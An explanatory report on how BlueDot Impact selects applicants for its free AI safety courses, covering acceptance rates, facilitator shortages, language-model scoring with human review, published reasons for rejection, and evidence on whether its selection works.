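# BlueDot Impact's selective admissions for free AI safety courses

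## What does BlueDot offer, and how many applicants does it admit?

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and on biosecurity. Its AI courses, which many people still know by their older name, AI Safety Fundamentals, are a common way into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Participants read set material, then discuss it online in a cohort of about eight people, led by a facilitator who knows the subject. Anyone can read the material, but joining a cohort requires an application, and BlueDot turns many applicants down.

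### From a reading group to four courses

The courses began in Cambridge, England. In 2020 the AI safety group there discussed one paper or blog post at a time, and newcomers without a background in the subject tended to come once and not return. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered to put together a structured curriculum. In early 2021 Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, tested it on ten leaders of AI safety groups, in two cohorts of five. That summer EA Cambridge, the local group of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), ran a second round open to applicants from anywhere.

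The organisers set up BlueDot Impact as a separate body in 2022 because they wanted to work only on the courses, according to its founding announcement. The programme was then called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI that can do most of what people can do. The programme became AI Safety Fundamentals, with sister programmes on biosecurity and alternative proteins. BlueDot Impact later dropped the separate names and websites, which had split its technical staff's time, and moved everything under its own name.

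By late 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation had trained more than 10,000 people, raised $71 million and built a team of 20, most of them in San Francisco and London. The same page lists 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 for 2026. These are almost certainly running totals, because when BlueDot merged its websites, it gave 3,500 as the total number of people it had trained so far, and it had roughly 2,500 participants during 2024, close to the difference between the 2023 and 2024 figures.

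### What a course involves

BlueDot Impact now runs four free courses. It says each takes 25 to 40 hours, which participants can complete in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on where AI development is heading, what could go wrong and what people might do about it. It has five units, taken over five days or five weeks. For each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight peers for a two-hour video call with a facilitator. *Technical AI Safety* and *Biosecurity* follow much the same pattern over six days or six weeks, with two to three hours of preparation per unit. *Frontier AI Governance* takes the longest, at about 40 hours, with four or five hours of readings and exercises before each two-hour discussion. None of the courses has a fixed timetable, so applicants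 say when they are free and BlueDot tries to fit them into a group.

### What is open to everyone, and what needs an application

The public curriculum, made up of readings and exercises, is free online to anyone. Jones (2024) reported in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, based on BlueDot's user interviews and feedback, that participants in 2024 liked being able to open it without signing in. Other groups may reuse the materials to run their own courses. BlueDot Impact also offers *Future of AI*, a self-paced introduction of about 90 minutes with videos and interactive demonstrations. People can start it immediately without applying, and they receive a certificate at the end. Those who want to take the technical course but lack the background can take a similar two-hour introduction to how AI models work.

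Successful applicants mostly gain access to other people. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact said that the reasons to apply, given that the materials are free, were access to a community of more than 8,000 people, grants and one-to-one advice. It lists a place in the community's Slack workspace, a certificate and career support among the things that accepted participants receive and members of independent groups do not. BlueDot Impact also makes a second selection during the technical course, introducing especially promising participants to hiring managers and people who run fellowships.

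It is harder to say how much the cohort adds to the reading. After the summer 2021 round, participants rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10 and the readings 7.5, but only 83 of the 168 people admitted filled in the form. Many of them said the weekly meeting made them do the reading, a benefit that a rating of the readings would not measure. Rejected applicants lose less if they already have the discipline to read on their own and a few knowledgeable friends.

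### The acceptance rates

The acceptance rate is the share of applicants to one course round who receive an offer. Figures exist for only some rounds, and the table lists them by date. "Alignment" is the older name of the technical course. It refers to the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

| Date | Course | Applications and places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | AGI safety, with some governance groups | about 260 applications, 168 places | about 65% |
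| 2022 | Alignment | 450 applications, 342 offers | 76% |
| March 2025 | Governance (12 weeks) | no count | 47% |
| March 2025 | Alignment (12 weeks) | no count | 28% |
| March 2025 | Economics of Transformative AI (9 weeks) | no count | 27% |
| March 2025 | Introduction to Transformative AI (5 days) | no count | roughly 60–70% |
| April 2026 | AGI Strategy | no count | under 50% |

The 2022 numbers come from BlueDot Impact's later study of what became of that year's participants. The March 2025 rates describe the most recent rounds at that time. For 2026, BlueDot Impact says only that it rejects more than half of applications to AGI Strategy, so the admission rate is under 50% but could be 45% or 20%.

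The alignment course seems to have become harder to enter. Its admission rate fell from 76% in 2022 to 28% by March 2025, and demand grew in between. The 2022 round drew 450 applications, while Jones, who worked on the course at BlueDot, described reading over a thousand for the round that began in March 2024. The table's other rows cover different courses that take different amounts of time, so the table as a whole doesn't show a single trend. The five-day introduction had 20 places per run, according to BlueDot Impact, and ran almost every week, whereas a given 12-week course ran about every three months. AGI Strategy did not exist in March 2025, so its figure cannot show whether BlueDot has become stricter since then.

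The acceptance rate also depends heavily on who applies. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) breaks down one round of the course by where applicants had heard of it. BlueDot accepted 63% of those who came from LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk is a staple subject, and 58% of those from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but 15% of those from the YouTube channel Rational Animations and 14% of those from BlueDot's own LinkedIn advertisements. More advertising for that round would probably have lowered the overall rate even if BlueDot had applied the same standard. The overall rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chances of an applicant who already follows the field.

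A smaller distortion is that the rates count applications to a round, and BlueDot has accepted some people only on their third or fourth attempt. Each of those people adds two or three rejections, so the share of people who eventually get in must be higher than the share accepted on any one try. The published figures are not enough to calculate how much higher.

### Why a free online course runs out of places

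Any number of people can read a web page, but a discussion group needs a facilitator and stops working if it grows too large. In a two-hour session with eight participants, each can speak for at most fifteen minutes on average. For the March 2024 round, Jones generally capped groups at eight or nine, but let some exceed that when many people needed to switch groups. Offering more places therefore requires more groups and more facilitator time.

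For the summer 2021 round, the organisers had expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They had 28 facilitators, five of whom took two groups, which made 33 groups of about five people, or about 165 places. They admitted 168 people. They said they had accepted suitable applicants for whom they had enough facilitators, and had probably rejected many good ones.

The team was short of facilitators again in 2022 and sent last-minute messages asking people in its network to facilitate. BlueDot Impact later called the shortage "a significant barrier to growth". Jones was still describing the same limit in July 2024. The staff had debated whether to aim to admit every good applicant or only good applicants, a choice that affects borderline applications. Jones wrote that in practice BlueDot had not had this choice, because the number of facilitators it could attract had usually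 set the number of places, including in the March 2024 round.

BlueDot has more applicants than places, and because it doesn't charge for its courses, it relies on admissions decisions to limit numbers. It is funded mainly by grants. It considered charging, and Jones explains why it decided against asking for payment upfront. Interviewed applicants disagreed about what price was reasonable. The lowest price they would trust ranged from $10 to $500, and the highest they would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000. Several people who looked like very strong participants, particularly civil servants and students, said a fee would stop them from taking part.

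Facilitators cost BlueDot a modest amount. By early 2025, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?* listed pay of £1,180 for leading one group through a full course, including training, and £2,120 for leading two. With eight people in a group, that is roughly £150 a place for a new facilitator and less for one who takes a second group. A hundred more groups, each with a newly trained facilitator, would have cost £118,000 in fees and provided places for around 800 people. BlueDot would also have needed staff time to find and check a hundred competent facilitators, and that time was probably scarcer than the money. According to BlueDot Impact, local organisers who want to lead an official group today must either have facilitated for BlueDot before or know the field deeply.

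### What has changed since 2024

BlueDot Impact's first remedy was to recruit Teaching Fellows instead of relying on ad hoc volunteers. Fellows work half-time to full-time and lead five to ten courses each. BlueDot tests candidates in a mock discussion before taking them on, and credits the Fellows with larger courses and better discussions. It also automated most of the administration. Course logistics took one person three months of full-time work in 2022, but about a fifth of one person's time by 2024.

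The courses are also shorter. BlueDot has replaced the 12-week alignment and governance courses of early 2025 with six-week ones, and the technical course no longer includes a project phase. People can instead apply for a separate "Project Sprint" after finishing. A facilitator can now lead two part-time groups in succession, or several intensive ones, in the time one group used to take. BlueDot moved to monthly courses in 2025, and in November 2026 it advertised application deadlines for all four courses within a fortnight of each other. An applicant who misses a round now loses much less time than they would have two years ago.

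Lack of money no longer seems to be the obstacle to admitting more applicants. According to Good Ventures, a foundation that works with the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy recommended $25,649,888 over three years for BlueDot's general support. Around the end of 2025, BlueDot Impact described itself as a team of five that had raised $34 million since 2022. About a year later, it had raised $71 million, had 20 staff and planned to grow to 50 within 12 months. Some of this growth supports work other than courses. BlueDot has separate staff for grants, in-person programmes and "talent investing", and it had given out $12.6 million in grants by late 2026.

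The number of places has still grown considerably. If the yearly totals are cumulative, BlueDot trained at least 6,500 people in less than two years after the end of 2024, against about 3,500 in all the years before. Yet in April 2026 it was still rejecting more than half of AGI Strategy applicants. This may be partly because applications grew as fast as places, but BlueDot's 2026 terms for local groups suggest that its admission standard also limits numbers. A qualified local organiser can lead an official cohort at BlueDot's normal pay, but participants must go through the standard application review, and the cohort does not run if too few of them meet BlueDot's standard. Places then go unfilled even though a facilitator and funding are available. Jones said that BlueDot did not have a choice in 2024 between admitting every good applicant and admitting only good ones, but it now seems to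 have one.

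## How does BlueDot choose, and how much does it tell applicants?

In 2024, BlueDot decided most applications based on the answers to three open questions. Jones wrote that for the alignment course that began in March 2024, staff scored each application on several metrics, then added some subjective judgement and gave it one of five grades, from "strong no" through "neutral" to "strong yes". After a second look, they usually accepted people with a "weak yes" or "strong yes" and some of those graded "neutral". A quarter of the people on the course had a neutral grade.

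Reviewers also leaned slightly towards professionals and away from high-school students. For the next round, Jones planned to favour PhD students as well, give undergraduates lower priority and use writing quality to help decide borderline cases. Jones decided not to consider applicants' countries, partly because doing so seemed unfair. BlueDot also ignored where applicants had heard of the course, unless they mentioned it in their answers.

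### Scoring by language model

BlueDot built a tool that now does most of the scoring with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and published the code. According to the notes accompanying BlueDot Impact's *ai-evaluator-extension*, manual scoring took a lot of time, and it was hard to get different reviewers to give the same person the same score. The tool cut the time to review 1,000 applications from ten working days to two, according to BlueDot Impact's *Tech Lead*, a job advertisement from September 2025. With eight-hour days, that is about one minute per application instead of five.

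BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 15 October, gives the most recent account of the procedure. For each course, staff identify the skills, experience and attributes that suggest someone will succeed, and turn these into numerical scoring rubrics. They score a random sample of applications by hand and check that the model's scores match their own. The model then scores incoming applications, and staff keep checking some of its scores at random. A human reviews every applicant and makes the decision, using the scores and any other information BlueDot has, which may come from LinkedIn or GitHub. BlueDot can also flag people who score badly but might still suit the course.

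An average of one minute is short for a human review, though the clearest cases probably take a few seconds and the difficult ones several minutes. In *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, the recruitment service Jack and Jill sought someone who could process more than 100 applications a day, which would allow just under five minutes each.

The procedure therefore still works broadly as it did in 2024, with scores first and a human judgement afterwards. BlueDot has not made public whether it still uses the five grades, where it sets the cutoff, how much the open questions count or whether it still prefers professionals. The rubrics and their weights do not appear to be public either. The published code does not include them, because staff enter the criteria when they use the tool.

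### The reasons for rejection

BlueDot has published two counts of the problems in applications it rejected in 2024, one for April's governance round (BlueDot Impact, 2024) and one for June's alignment round (BlueDot Impact, *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*, 2024). Both use BlueDot's term "path to impact" for an applicant's account of what they will do after the course and how it would reduce risks from AI.

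| Problem with the application | Governance, April 2024 | Alignment, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague path to impact | 37% | 54% |
| Misread the course's focus | 32% | 35% |
| Overly complex path to impact | 17% | under 1% |
| Contradictory goals | 6% | under 1% |
| Unclear achievements | no figure | 3% |
| No achievements stated | no figure | 2% |
| Anything else | 8% | 5% |

Applicants who misread the focus often wanted training for a different job. BlueDot's example for governance is a lawyer at a bank who will have to make sure it complies with the EU's AI Act. A lawyer at the Irish authority that regulates Google, Meta and OpenAI would be a good fit, because that person helps decide how governments treat the companies building advanced AI.

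In some cases, "misread" describes a difference of opinion. BlueDot's alignment examples include a data scientist who wants to develop new ways to remove racial and gender bias from credit models. BlueDot calls this person a moderate fit. It would probably accept them if they had strong technical skills, but would prioritise people working on catastrophic risks while places were limited. BlueDot argues that far fewer people work on catastrophic risks, relative to their scale, than on the harms AI causes now. An applicant could understand that argument and still disagree with it.

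An overly complex path has too many steps before any work on AI governance. In BlueDot's made-up example, a student plans a master's degree in environmental policy, perhaps a PhD, a few years in investment banking and a software start-up, and only then a body that audits AI models. BlueDot says it does accept unusual plans, usually when it sees a small chance of enormous success or a high chance of moderate success.

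These percentages are weaker evidence about how to get in than they look. For the alignment count, BlueDot made all its decisions first, then used a language model to sort the rejected applications into seven categories and spot-checked random samples. It stated in a footnote that the categories were not admissions criteria. An applicant with poor technical skills and a vague plan could therefore appear under "vague path to impact" even if BlueDot had rejected them because of their skills. This may partly explain why only 5% were put in the leftover category, which consisted mainly of people who didn't seem to have relevant skills or impressive achievements.

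BlueDot also published no matching count for the people it accepted. If 54% of rejected applicants had a vague path to impact but only 5% of accepted ones did, vagueness would almost rule an applicant out, whereas it would hardly matter if half of the accepted applicants were vague too. In a review of the March 2024 round, Jones found that "strong yes" applicants often had clearer paths to impact. But among people who had got in with a neutral grade and then done well, the main problem with their applications had been a vague path. In that round, at least, vagueness seems to have lowered an applicant's grade without always keeping them out.

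### A vague answer and a strong one

BlueDot illustrates the difference with made-up answers. In the vague one for the governance course, the applicant expects AI to transform society within five years and wants to be at the forefront of making its use safe. They hope a broad understanding of AI governance will help them make better career decisions, and they have long wanted to become a leader in their field. A reviewer learns nothing from this about who the applicant is or what they would do in the month after the course. BlueDot reused the answer as its vague example for the alignment course, changing little more than the name of the subject.

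In one of the strong answers, an actuary at a large insurance company wants to move into AI governance research. After talking to friends in the field, the actuary thinks a background in insurance could help estimate risks from AI. To test the idea, they spent an afternoon building a small spreadsheet to estimate how much AI might add to cybersecurity risk over the next ten years, and enjoyed it. They want the course to show them where their skills would be most useful and to introduce them to people. Afterwards they plan to apply for jobs at places like GovAI and Epoch, two research organisations, hoping that better estimates of AI risks will help others decide which risks to tackle first.

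From the second answer, the reviewer learns where the applicant is starting from and which employers they have in mind. The answer also gives some evidence that the applicant would like the work, and a reason the work would make AI safer. The actuary has no credentials in AI, and the only proof of effort is a few conversations and one afternoon of work on a spreadsheet.

Applicants can also give a strong answer without being certain of their plans. Another of BlueDot's fictional successful applicants is finishing a master's degree in international relations and can't decide between AI policy and climate advocacy. The applicant names two policy fellowships to apply for if they choose AI policy, and wants the course to help them decide.

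BlueDot invented all these applicants to protect real people's privacy. The samples are a good guide to what BlueDot intended to reward in 2024, but they can't show how consistently reviewers rewarded it.

### What BlueDot has asked for since

The later advice puts more weight on what applicants have already done. After reviewing about 1,000 applications for the Technical AI Safety course, BlueDot Impact reported that most rejected applicants had made at least one of three mistakes, though it gave no percentages. Some misunderstood the course's purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes through technical work, some were not technically ready, and others gave too little evidence that they were committed to making AI safer. BlueDot looked for evidence such as organising a reading group, building a tool or setting aside serious time to change career. The top 20% of applicants seemed ready for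 bold steps such as founding an organisation.

BlueDot's advice on technical readiness is harder to interpret. BlueDot does not require a computer science degree and has accepted people from philosophy and biology. It does want proof that applicants have worked with the ideas, for instance by training a small neural network or writing an explanation of a technical concept, and says watching videos is not enough. But its current course page says that BlueDot's own two-hour introduction provides enough background, and encourages people who don't quite match its descriptions to apply anyway. Both statements can be true if two hours is enough to follow the course but not to win a place on it, in which case an applicant who had read only the course page would not know that they needed more to get in.

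In advice for AGI Strategy applicants published in April 2026, Li-Lian Ang writes that BlueDot Impact wants people who are "already taking action", for example by applying for jobs, going to events, writing, building things or talking to people in the field. Applicants should have a specific reason to take the course now and expect to act on it within six months. A plan to "apply for fellowships" is too general, and BlueDot sees that line in dozens of applications every round. Reviewers also treat the effort in an application as a sign of how someone will behave in a discussion group. They have rejected people with impressive CVs who wrote three words.

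The undecided master's student from 2024 might do less well under this advice, because they had named some next steps but not yet taken any. This is an inference from the advice's wording, and BlueDot has not said that it raised the standard.

Frontier AI Governance is even harder to enter. Joshua Landes wrote for BlueDot Impact in April 2026 that it rejected about 75% of applicants to the course, and that most of those rejected were "applying to the wrong course" rather than bad candidates. Landes said applicants needed AGI Strategy or an equivalent background, and warned that BlueDot might still reject AGI Strategy graduates, especially if their main next step was to take another course. Later that year, BlueDot said on its course page that applicants did not need to have taken a previous BlueDot course. Anyone relying on the April post would have been misinformed, and BlueDot's blog listed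 no newer post about admissions by mid-November.

### How much an applicant can find out

Anyone willing to search can learn a good deal about how BlueDot chooses. BlueDot has explained its rejections with percentages and sample answers, which few free courses do, and Jones wrote publicly that it had probably turned away some people it should have accepted. This openness was deliberate. In *Working in public*, BlueDot said it would try to publish more of its internal documents and systems, partly to help potential applicants understand how it operates.

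The information is not always where an applicant would look, though. Jones described the preference for professionals over undergraduates in a review written mainly for Jones and one colleague. BlueDot's two advice posts from the same year do not mention it, so an undergraduate could have followed every tip without knowing their career stage counted against them. BlueDot also tells applicants in its privacy policy, but not in its advice, that they may have a legal right to give their own view, contest the decision and ask a human to redo the scoring.

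BlueDot does not seem to have explained why it keeps the rubrics private. A plausible reason is that applicants, or their chatbots, would tailor their answers to them. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, had some trouble of this kind with its first 700 or so applications. Jacob wrote in *Lateral Workshop applications* that some answers seemed to be guesses at what the reviewers wanted to hear, and that applications written by language models consistently did worse.

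That would be a reason to hide the exact scoring, but not to withhold figures on accepted applicants. Jacob also wrote that the workshop decided to interview nearly everyone who set out the field's priorities clearly. This is more useful to an applicant than a list of faults in rejected applications, because it links a feature of the application to success. BlueDot could provide similar information by applying its 2024 classification to the people it admitted, with little risk of helping anyone game the process.

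### Rejection letters and individual feedback

General advice does not tell an applicant why they were rejected. In 2026, someone who runs an AI safety fellowship in Lisbon argued on the EA Forum that organisations should do more for the people they reject, because a discouraging letter may drive motivated people out of the field. The organiser had collected rejection letters from 26 organisations, including BlueDot, but did not reproduce them or comment on BlueDot's specifically. The organiser praised five other organisations for their letters and criticised a few unnamed ones for sending almost no feedback, so the post does not show whether BlueDot's letter is good or bad.

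The organiser proposed different rejection letters for people who nearly got in, people who need more preparation, people who applied to the wrong kind of programme and people who are unlikely ever to be a good fit. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, already has seven versions. If most of the people BlueDot rejects from Frontier AI Governance have chosen the wrong course, as Landes believes, BlueDot could tell them so in a standard letter with almost no extra work. A language model could choose the letter, much as one sorted the rejections in 2024. But BlueDot would have to base the choice on the actual reason for each decision, or it would give people reasons that played no part in their rejection.

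Personal feedback would take much more time. One commenter replied that running a selection process is already a huge amount of work and that not every organisation has time to write to applicants individually. Feedback can also create legal risk in some countries if it suggests unlawful discrimination. As a compromise, the commenter suggested giving individual comments to people who reach the final stages and general comments to those who fail the first screening, ideally describing what strong and weak candidates did differently.

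The point about time applies to BlueDot. If it rejected 750 of 1,000 applicants and spent five minutes writing to each, the letters would take nearly eight working days, four times as long as the whole review took in 2025. Its applicants have also put in little work compared with someone who has reached the third round of a research fellowship. BlueDot roughly meets the commenter's standard by publishing posts with weak and strong sample answers, provided that its rejection letter links to those posts.

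Harsher complaints about rejection letters concern other programmes. One writer, who received several rejections before joining the research fellowship MATS, found it hollow when organisations said they were impressed by an applicant they were turning down. The writer wanted fellowships to back up such praise with letters of recommendation. The seven programmes on the writer's list were all fellowships or similar research programmes, and BlueDot ran none of them.

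Other organisations often recommend BlueDot in their rejection letters. Almost half of the letters in the Lisbon collection did so, which the organiser noted is frustrating for people who have already taken its courses. The organiser also classed those courses as introductory programmes with a low bar for entry. But BlueDot rejected three-quarters of applicants to one course and more than half to another, so some people who follow the recommendation will be rejected again.

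## Does the selection find the right people, and what does it cost?

BlueDot has published one check on whether its admissions grades predict how participants do, with mixed results. In July 2024, Jones compared participants on the March 2024 alignment course who had received the top grade, "strong yes", with everyone else on the course. Facilitators recommended 11% of the "strong yes" group as especially promising, against 5% of the rest. The two groups were almost the same on other measures. High-quality projects came from 14% of the "strong yes" group and 12% of the rest, while 28% of the "strong yes" group and 30% of the rest missed at most one session.

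Only the gap in recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). A gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time if grades and recommendations were unrelated. But Jones tested three outcomes. If the grade predicted none of them and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about one time in nine.

"Strong yes" participants were often keener but also busier, and Jones suspected that these two tendencies had cancelled out. Many held senior jobs, and some skipped the project because they already did similar work for a living. If Jones was right, attendance and projects understate what these people got from the course or went on to do. Jones described the measures as rough and knew of several promising participants whom they had missed.

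### Limits of the 2024 review

People graded "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its strong participants, which Jones took as a sign that the grades had some predictive power. The comparison is partly circular, because BlueDot counted anyone with a "strong yes" grade as a strong participant, however they did on the course. Everyone else needed a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation. Suppose 5% of participants had a "strong yes", and 17% of people at every grade produced a high-quality project or earned a recommendation. The grades would then not predict performance on the course, but "neutral" participants would still make up only 20% of the strong ones.

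Jones also could not observe how rejected applicants would have done on the course, so the comparison covers only how well the grades rank the people who got in. Even if the grades are bad at this, they might be good at separating plausible applicants from unsuitable ones.

Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. Their applications had shown strong skills, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they had since entered AI safety or were seriously trying to. Jones gave no count, so the error rate is unknown. A search like this would overlook anyone who gave up on the field after being rejected, and losing those people does the most harm. The people Jones found had kept going without the course, so rejection may have delayed them by some months.

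### Attendance by career stage

Career stage seemed to be a better guide to attendance than the application grade. These are Jones's averages for the March 2024 course:

| Career stage | Sessions attended | Sessions attended, leaving out people who never came | Absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| High-school students | 4.5 | no figure | 3.4 |

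Going by the first two columns, about one in nine professionals and more than one in five undergraduates never came. Among people who did come, the gap in attendance was less than one session. Undergraduates may also have been somewhat more committed than their absences suggest, because BlueDot recorded an absence even when someone made up the session with another group that week. Still, undergraduates asked for more than their share of the switches that staff had to arrange by hand.

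BlueDot planned to track absences more closely and to remove people who missed many sessions without a good reason. It also wanted firmer commitments from high-school students, perhaps by asking them to complete the first session's exercises before it confirmed their places.

The evidence for some of the other planned changes was weaker. Jones wanted to favour PhD students because 27% of them had submitted a high-quality project, the highest rate of any career stage, while postdocs and professors had the lowest, at 6%. This reason is much weaker now that the course has no project phase. Jones also wanted to consider writing quality in borderline cases, because all the strong participants' applications in the review were clear. But Jones acknowledged that good writers were more likely to count as strong participants, because BlueDot judged projects partly on how clearly people wrote.

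### Later checks and other programmes

BlueDot had changed its application form partway through the March round, and Jones expected the June 2024 round to show whether the new form picked people more accurately. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reviewed that round but did not repeat the comparison between grades and results. Half of the participants submitted a project, up from 36%, and judges rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, up from 42%. Better selection may have contributed to these increases, but BlueDot had also kept people in the same cohort for the project phase, given them templates and examples, and recruited new judges. BlueDot does not seem to have published a later check of its grades.

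The closest comparison is a selective discussion programme that Yale's effective altruism group ran in summer 2020. The programme received 80 applications for 16 places, according to *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*. Organisers scored applicants on qualities such as altruism, open-mindedness and enthusiasm, and invited 44 of them to interview.

The Yale organisers later ranked participants from four rounds by how involved they became in the group, from those who dropped out to those who ran it. They then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the interview scores, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlations for the four rounds were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

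Each round had at most 17 participants, so these estimates are very imprecise. For the round with a correlation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. Commenters pointed out that the organisers had compared only people they admitted. One compared this to professional basketball, where height poorly predicts which players earn the most, even though teams are right to recruit tall people. The organisers replied that the objection applied less because they had accepted most of the people they interviewed in some rounds. They decided to admit everyone above a basic standard and to guarantee a later place to anyone who met it but whom there was no room for.

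A similar student group at the London School of Economics also found no link between applicants' total scores and their later engagement. Its scores did predict how well people contributed to discussions, and the group attributed the weak overall result to how it had combined the separate scores. BlueDot could have the same problem, since it also scores applicants on several criteria.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers 179 research fellows in three cohorts. Information from their applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. MATS concluded that it could at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth was "largely guesswork". It made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in its summer 2026 round, so its fellows are probably harder to tell apart than BlueDot's participants.

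BlueDot can probably recognise applicants who are clearly unsuitable. There is much less reason to trust its choice between two people near the cutoff.

### The case for turning people away

People who miss sessions make the course worse for the rest of their group. Late in the discussion phase, attendance was 71% in the March 2024 round and 67% in the June round, which would leave five or six people in a group of eight. BlueDot disbands cohorts that become too small. In June this split people up or changed their meeting times, which some participants and facilitators told Jones was frustrating. According to Jones, participants on the March course made 1,052 requests to switch cohorts, and staff handled 15% of them by hand. Earlier participants also complained that other people's bad microphones made the discussions worse.

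The Yale organisers made a similar case in *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*. They thought that less engaged members could set bad habits for a group, and that people would make more effort if they knew someone else had wanted their place. A small programme also needed only a few good moderators. Average attendance that summer was 95%, which the organisers attributed partly to careful selection and partly to the pandemic, when students had plenty of time and wanted company.

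BlueDot also selects applicants because, as it writes in *Avoid technical AI safety application mistakes*, "We need people who'll act on what they learn." When facilitators are scarce, giving a place to someone who is merely curious may mean turning away someone who would change career.

The attendance problem is a good reason to test whether people are reliable, but a weak reason to grade their career plans, since the grades in Jones's review did not predict engagement. BlueDot could ask everyone to complete an exercise before confirming their place, or remove absent participants early and fill the gaps. In March 2024 it tried automatically removing people who missed two sessions in a row, but a software bug removed some of the wrong people and the trial was inconclusive. The argument about acting on the course does justify looking at people's plans, but BlueDot has not published evidence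 that its reviewers can tell from an application who will carry them out.

### The good applicants BlueDot misses

In March 2025, an organiser who had built up effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary argued on the EA Forum that BlueDot would accidentally overlook more and more promising people as it grew. A process that wrongly rejects 5% of applicants would miss 50 people out of 1,000, but 250 out of 5,000. The organiser had met several people whom BlueDot had rejected and was excited about them. The organiser praised BlueDot but objected to the common advice to send everyone there instead of starting local courses.

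Jones told the organiser about having the same experience with rejected applicants, and said that many of them were simply bad at written applications. The plan to use writing quality in borderline cases would count against the same people again. Jones also reported that BlueDot had relaxed the form slightly, raising the guideline from four sentences per answer to seven after some applicants said that four were too few to express themselves.

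One commenter on the organiser's post thought quality mattered more than quantity, and preferred to rely on local organisers who know people's potential and to aim advertising at exceptional people. The organiser agreed about quality but argued that broad advertising also reaches some exceptional people, and that a course can filter out the rest. Another commenter, who had run an AI safety group for Australia and New Zealand and facilitated for BlueDot, said the comparison should be about the next people who would be admitted, not the average participant. Judging that would require asking BlueDot how promising it found the people it rejected.

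A member of BlueDot's team replied to the post and agreed with much of it. They wrote that BlueDot was still a tiny team of six doing something narrow, and that competition would push it to improve. The reply did not include an estimate of how many good applicants BlueDot had turned away.

### Everyone good, or only good people?

How much these missed applicants matter depends on BlueDot's goal. If it wants to admit every good applicant, each one it misses is a failure, and admitting a few weak participants is acceptable. If it wants only good participants, it should reject doubtful applicants, even though some of them would have done well.

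To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that 1,000 people apply for 300 places, and that 100 of the applicants would go on to contribute to AI safety. A lottery would admit 30 of those 100. A filter that made them twice as likely as other applicants to get in would admit about 55. The table also shows two ways of adding 100 places.

| Illustrative policy | Contributors admitted | Contributors missed | Contributors in a group of eight |
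|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 300 places | 30 | 70 | 0.8 |
| Filter, 300 places | 55 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Filter, then 100 more places by lottery | 61 | 39 | 1.2 |
| Filter, 400 places | 73 | 27 | 1.5 |

Groups benefit a lot from the filter, which nearly doubles their average number of contributors. In a group chosen by lottery, a contributor would often be the only one. The filter still misses almost half of the contributors. It is more accurate than Jones's figures on projects or engagement would suggest, but those figures cover only accepted people.

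Adding places would recover some of the missed contributors. BlueDot Impact put its 2022 cost at roughly £440 per student, and at that rate 100 more places would cost £44,000. They would bring in between 6 and 18 more contributors, at about £2,400 to £6,800 each, depending on whether the filter still worked on the remaining applicants. This looks cheap for an organisation as well funded as BlueDot if the course makes a real difference to those people, but the money would be wasted on any who would have contributed anyway.

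BlueDot has also considered being much more selective. In October 2024, Jones described the idea of admitting only people who were already strong in critical thinking, writing and judging research ideas, then building their motivation and knowledge. Few applicants would have qualified, and BlueDot would have had to redesign the course around them.

### The 25% figure

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. It does not define an impactful role or explain how it counted them. Even an accurate count would not show how much the course helped, because BlueDot chooses people who seem likely to get such roles. If 20 of every 100 graduates would have found one without the course, it added 5, but if only 5 would have, it added 20. The advertised figure is 25% in both cases, and BlueDot could raise it by admitting more people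 who were about to be hired.

In a follow-up of its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot Impact estimated that 18 of the 342 people offered a place were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 by 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. So 36% of the group worked in AI safety, but the course brought in at most about 6% who had not already been heading there. Based on survey answers, BlueDot also credited the course with helping the 85 who had already wanted to enter the field find useful work sooner. It did not report what happened to the 108 applicants who did not get an offer, an obvious comparison group.

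Those 20 people might struggle to get in today, now that BlueDot looks for applicants who are already taking action. If so, it is turning away the kind of person whose career the 2022 course changed most. A randomised evaluation of a programme helping women move into technology jobs found a similar problem. Mentors each picked two candidates. They leaned towards women who were likely to succeed without the programme, and did not choose those it would have helped most.

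*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes including BlueDot, found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now, which would cost BlueDot $10,000 for 200 people. Applicants just below the cutoff would be the most useful to survey, because they should differ little from those just above it. BlueDot could get a clearer answer by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery and following both the accepted and the rejected for a year or two.

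Someone who had rated applicants for ML4Good objected that a comparison at the cutoff would leave out the best few participants, who may account for most of a programme's impact. This is a serious problem for estimating a course's total value, but a much smaller one for deciding whether to admit more people, since the extra places would go to applicants near the cutoff.

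## What can a rejected applicant do?

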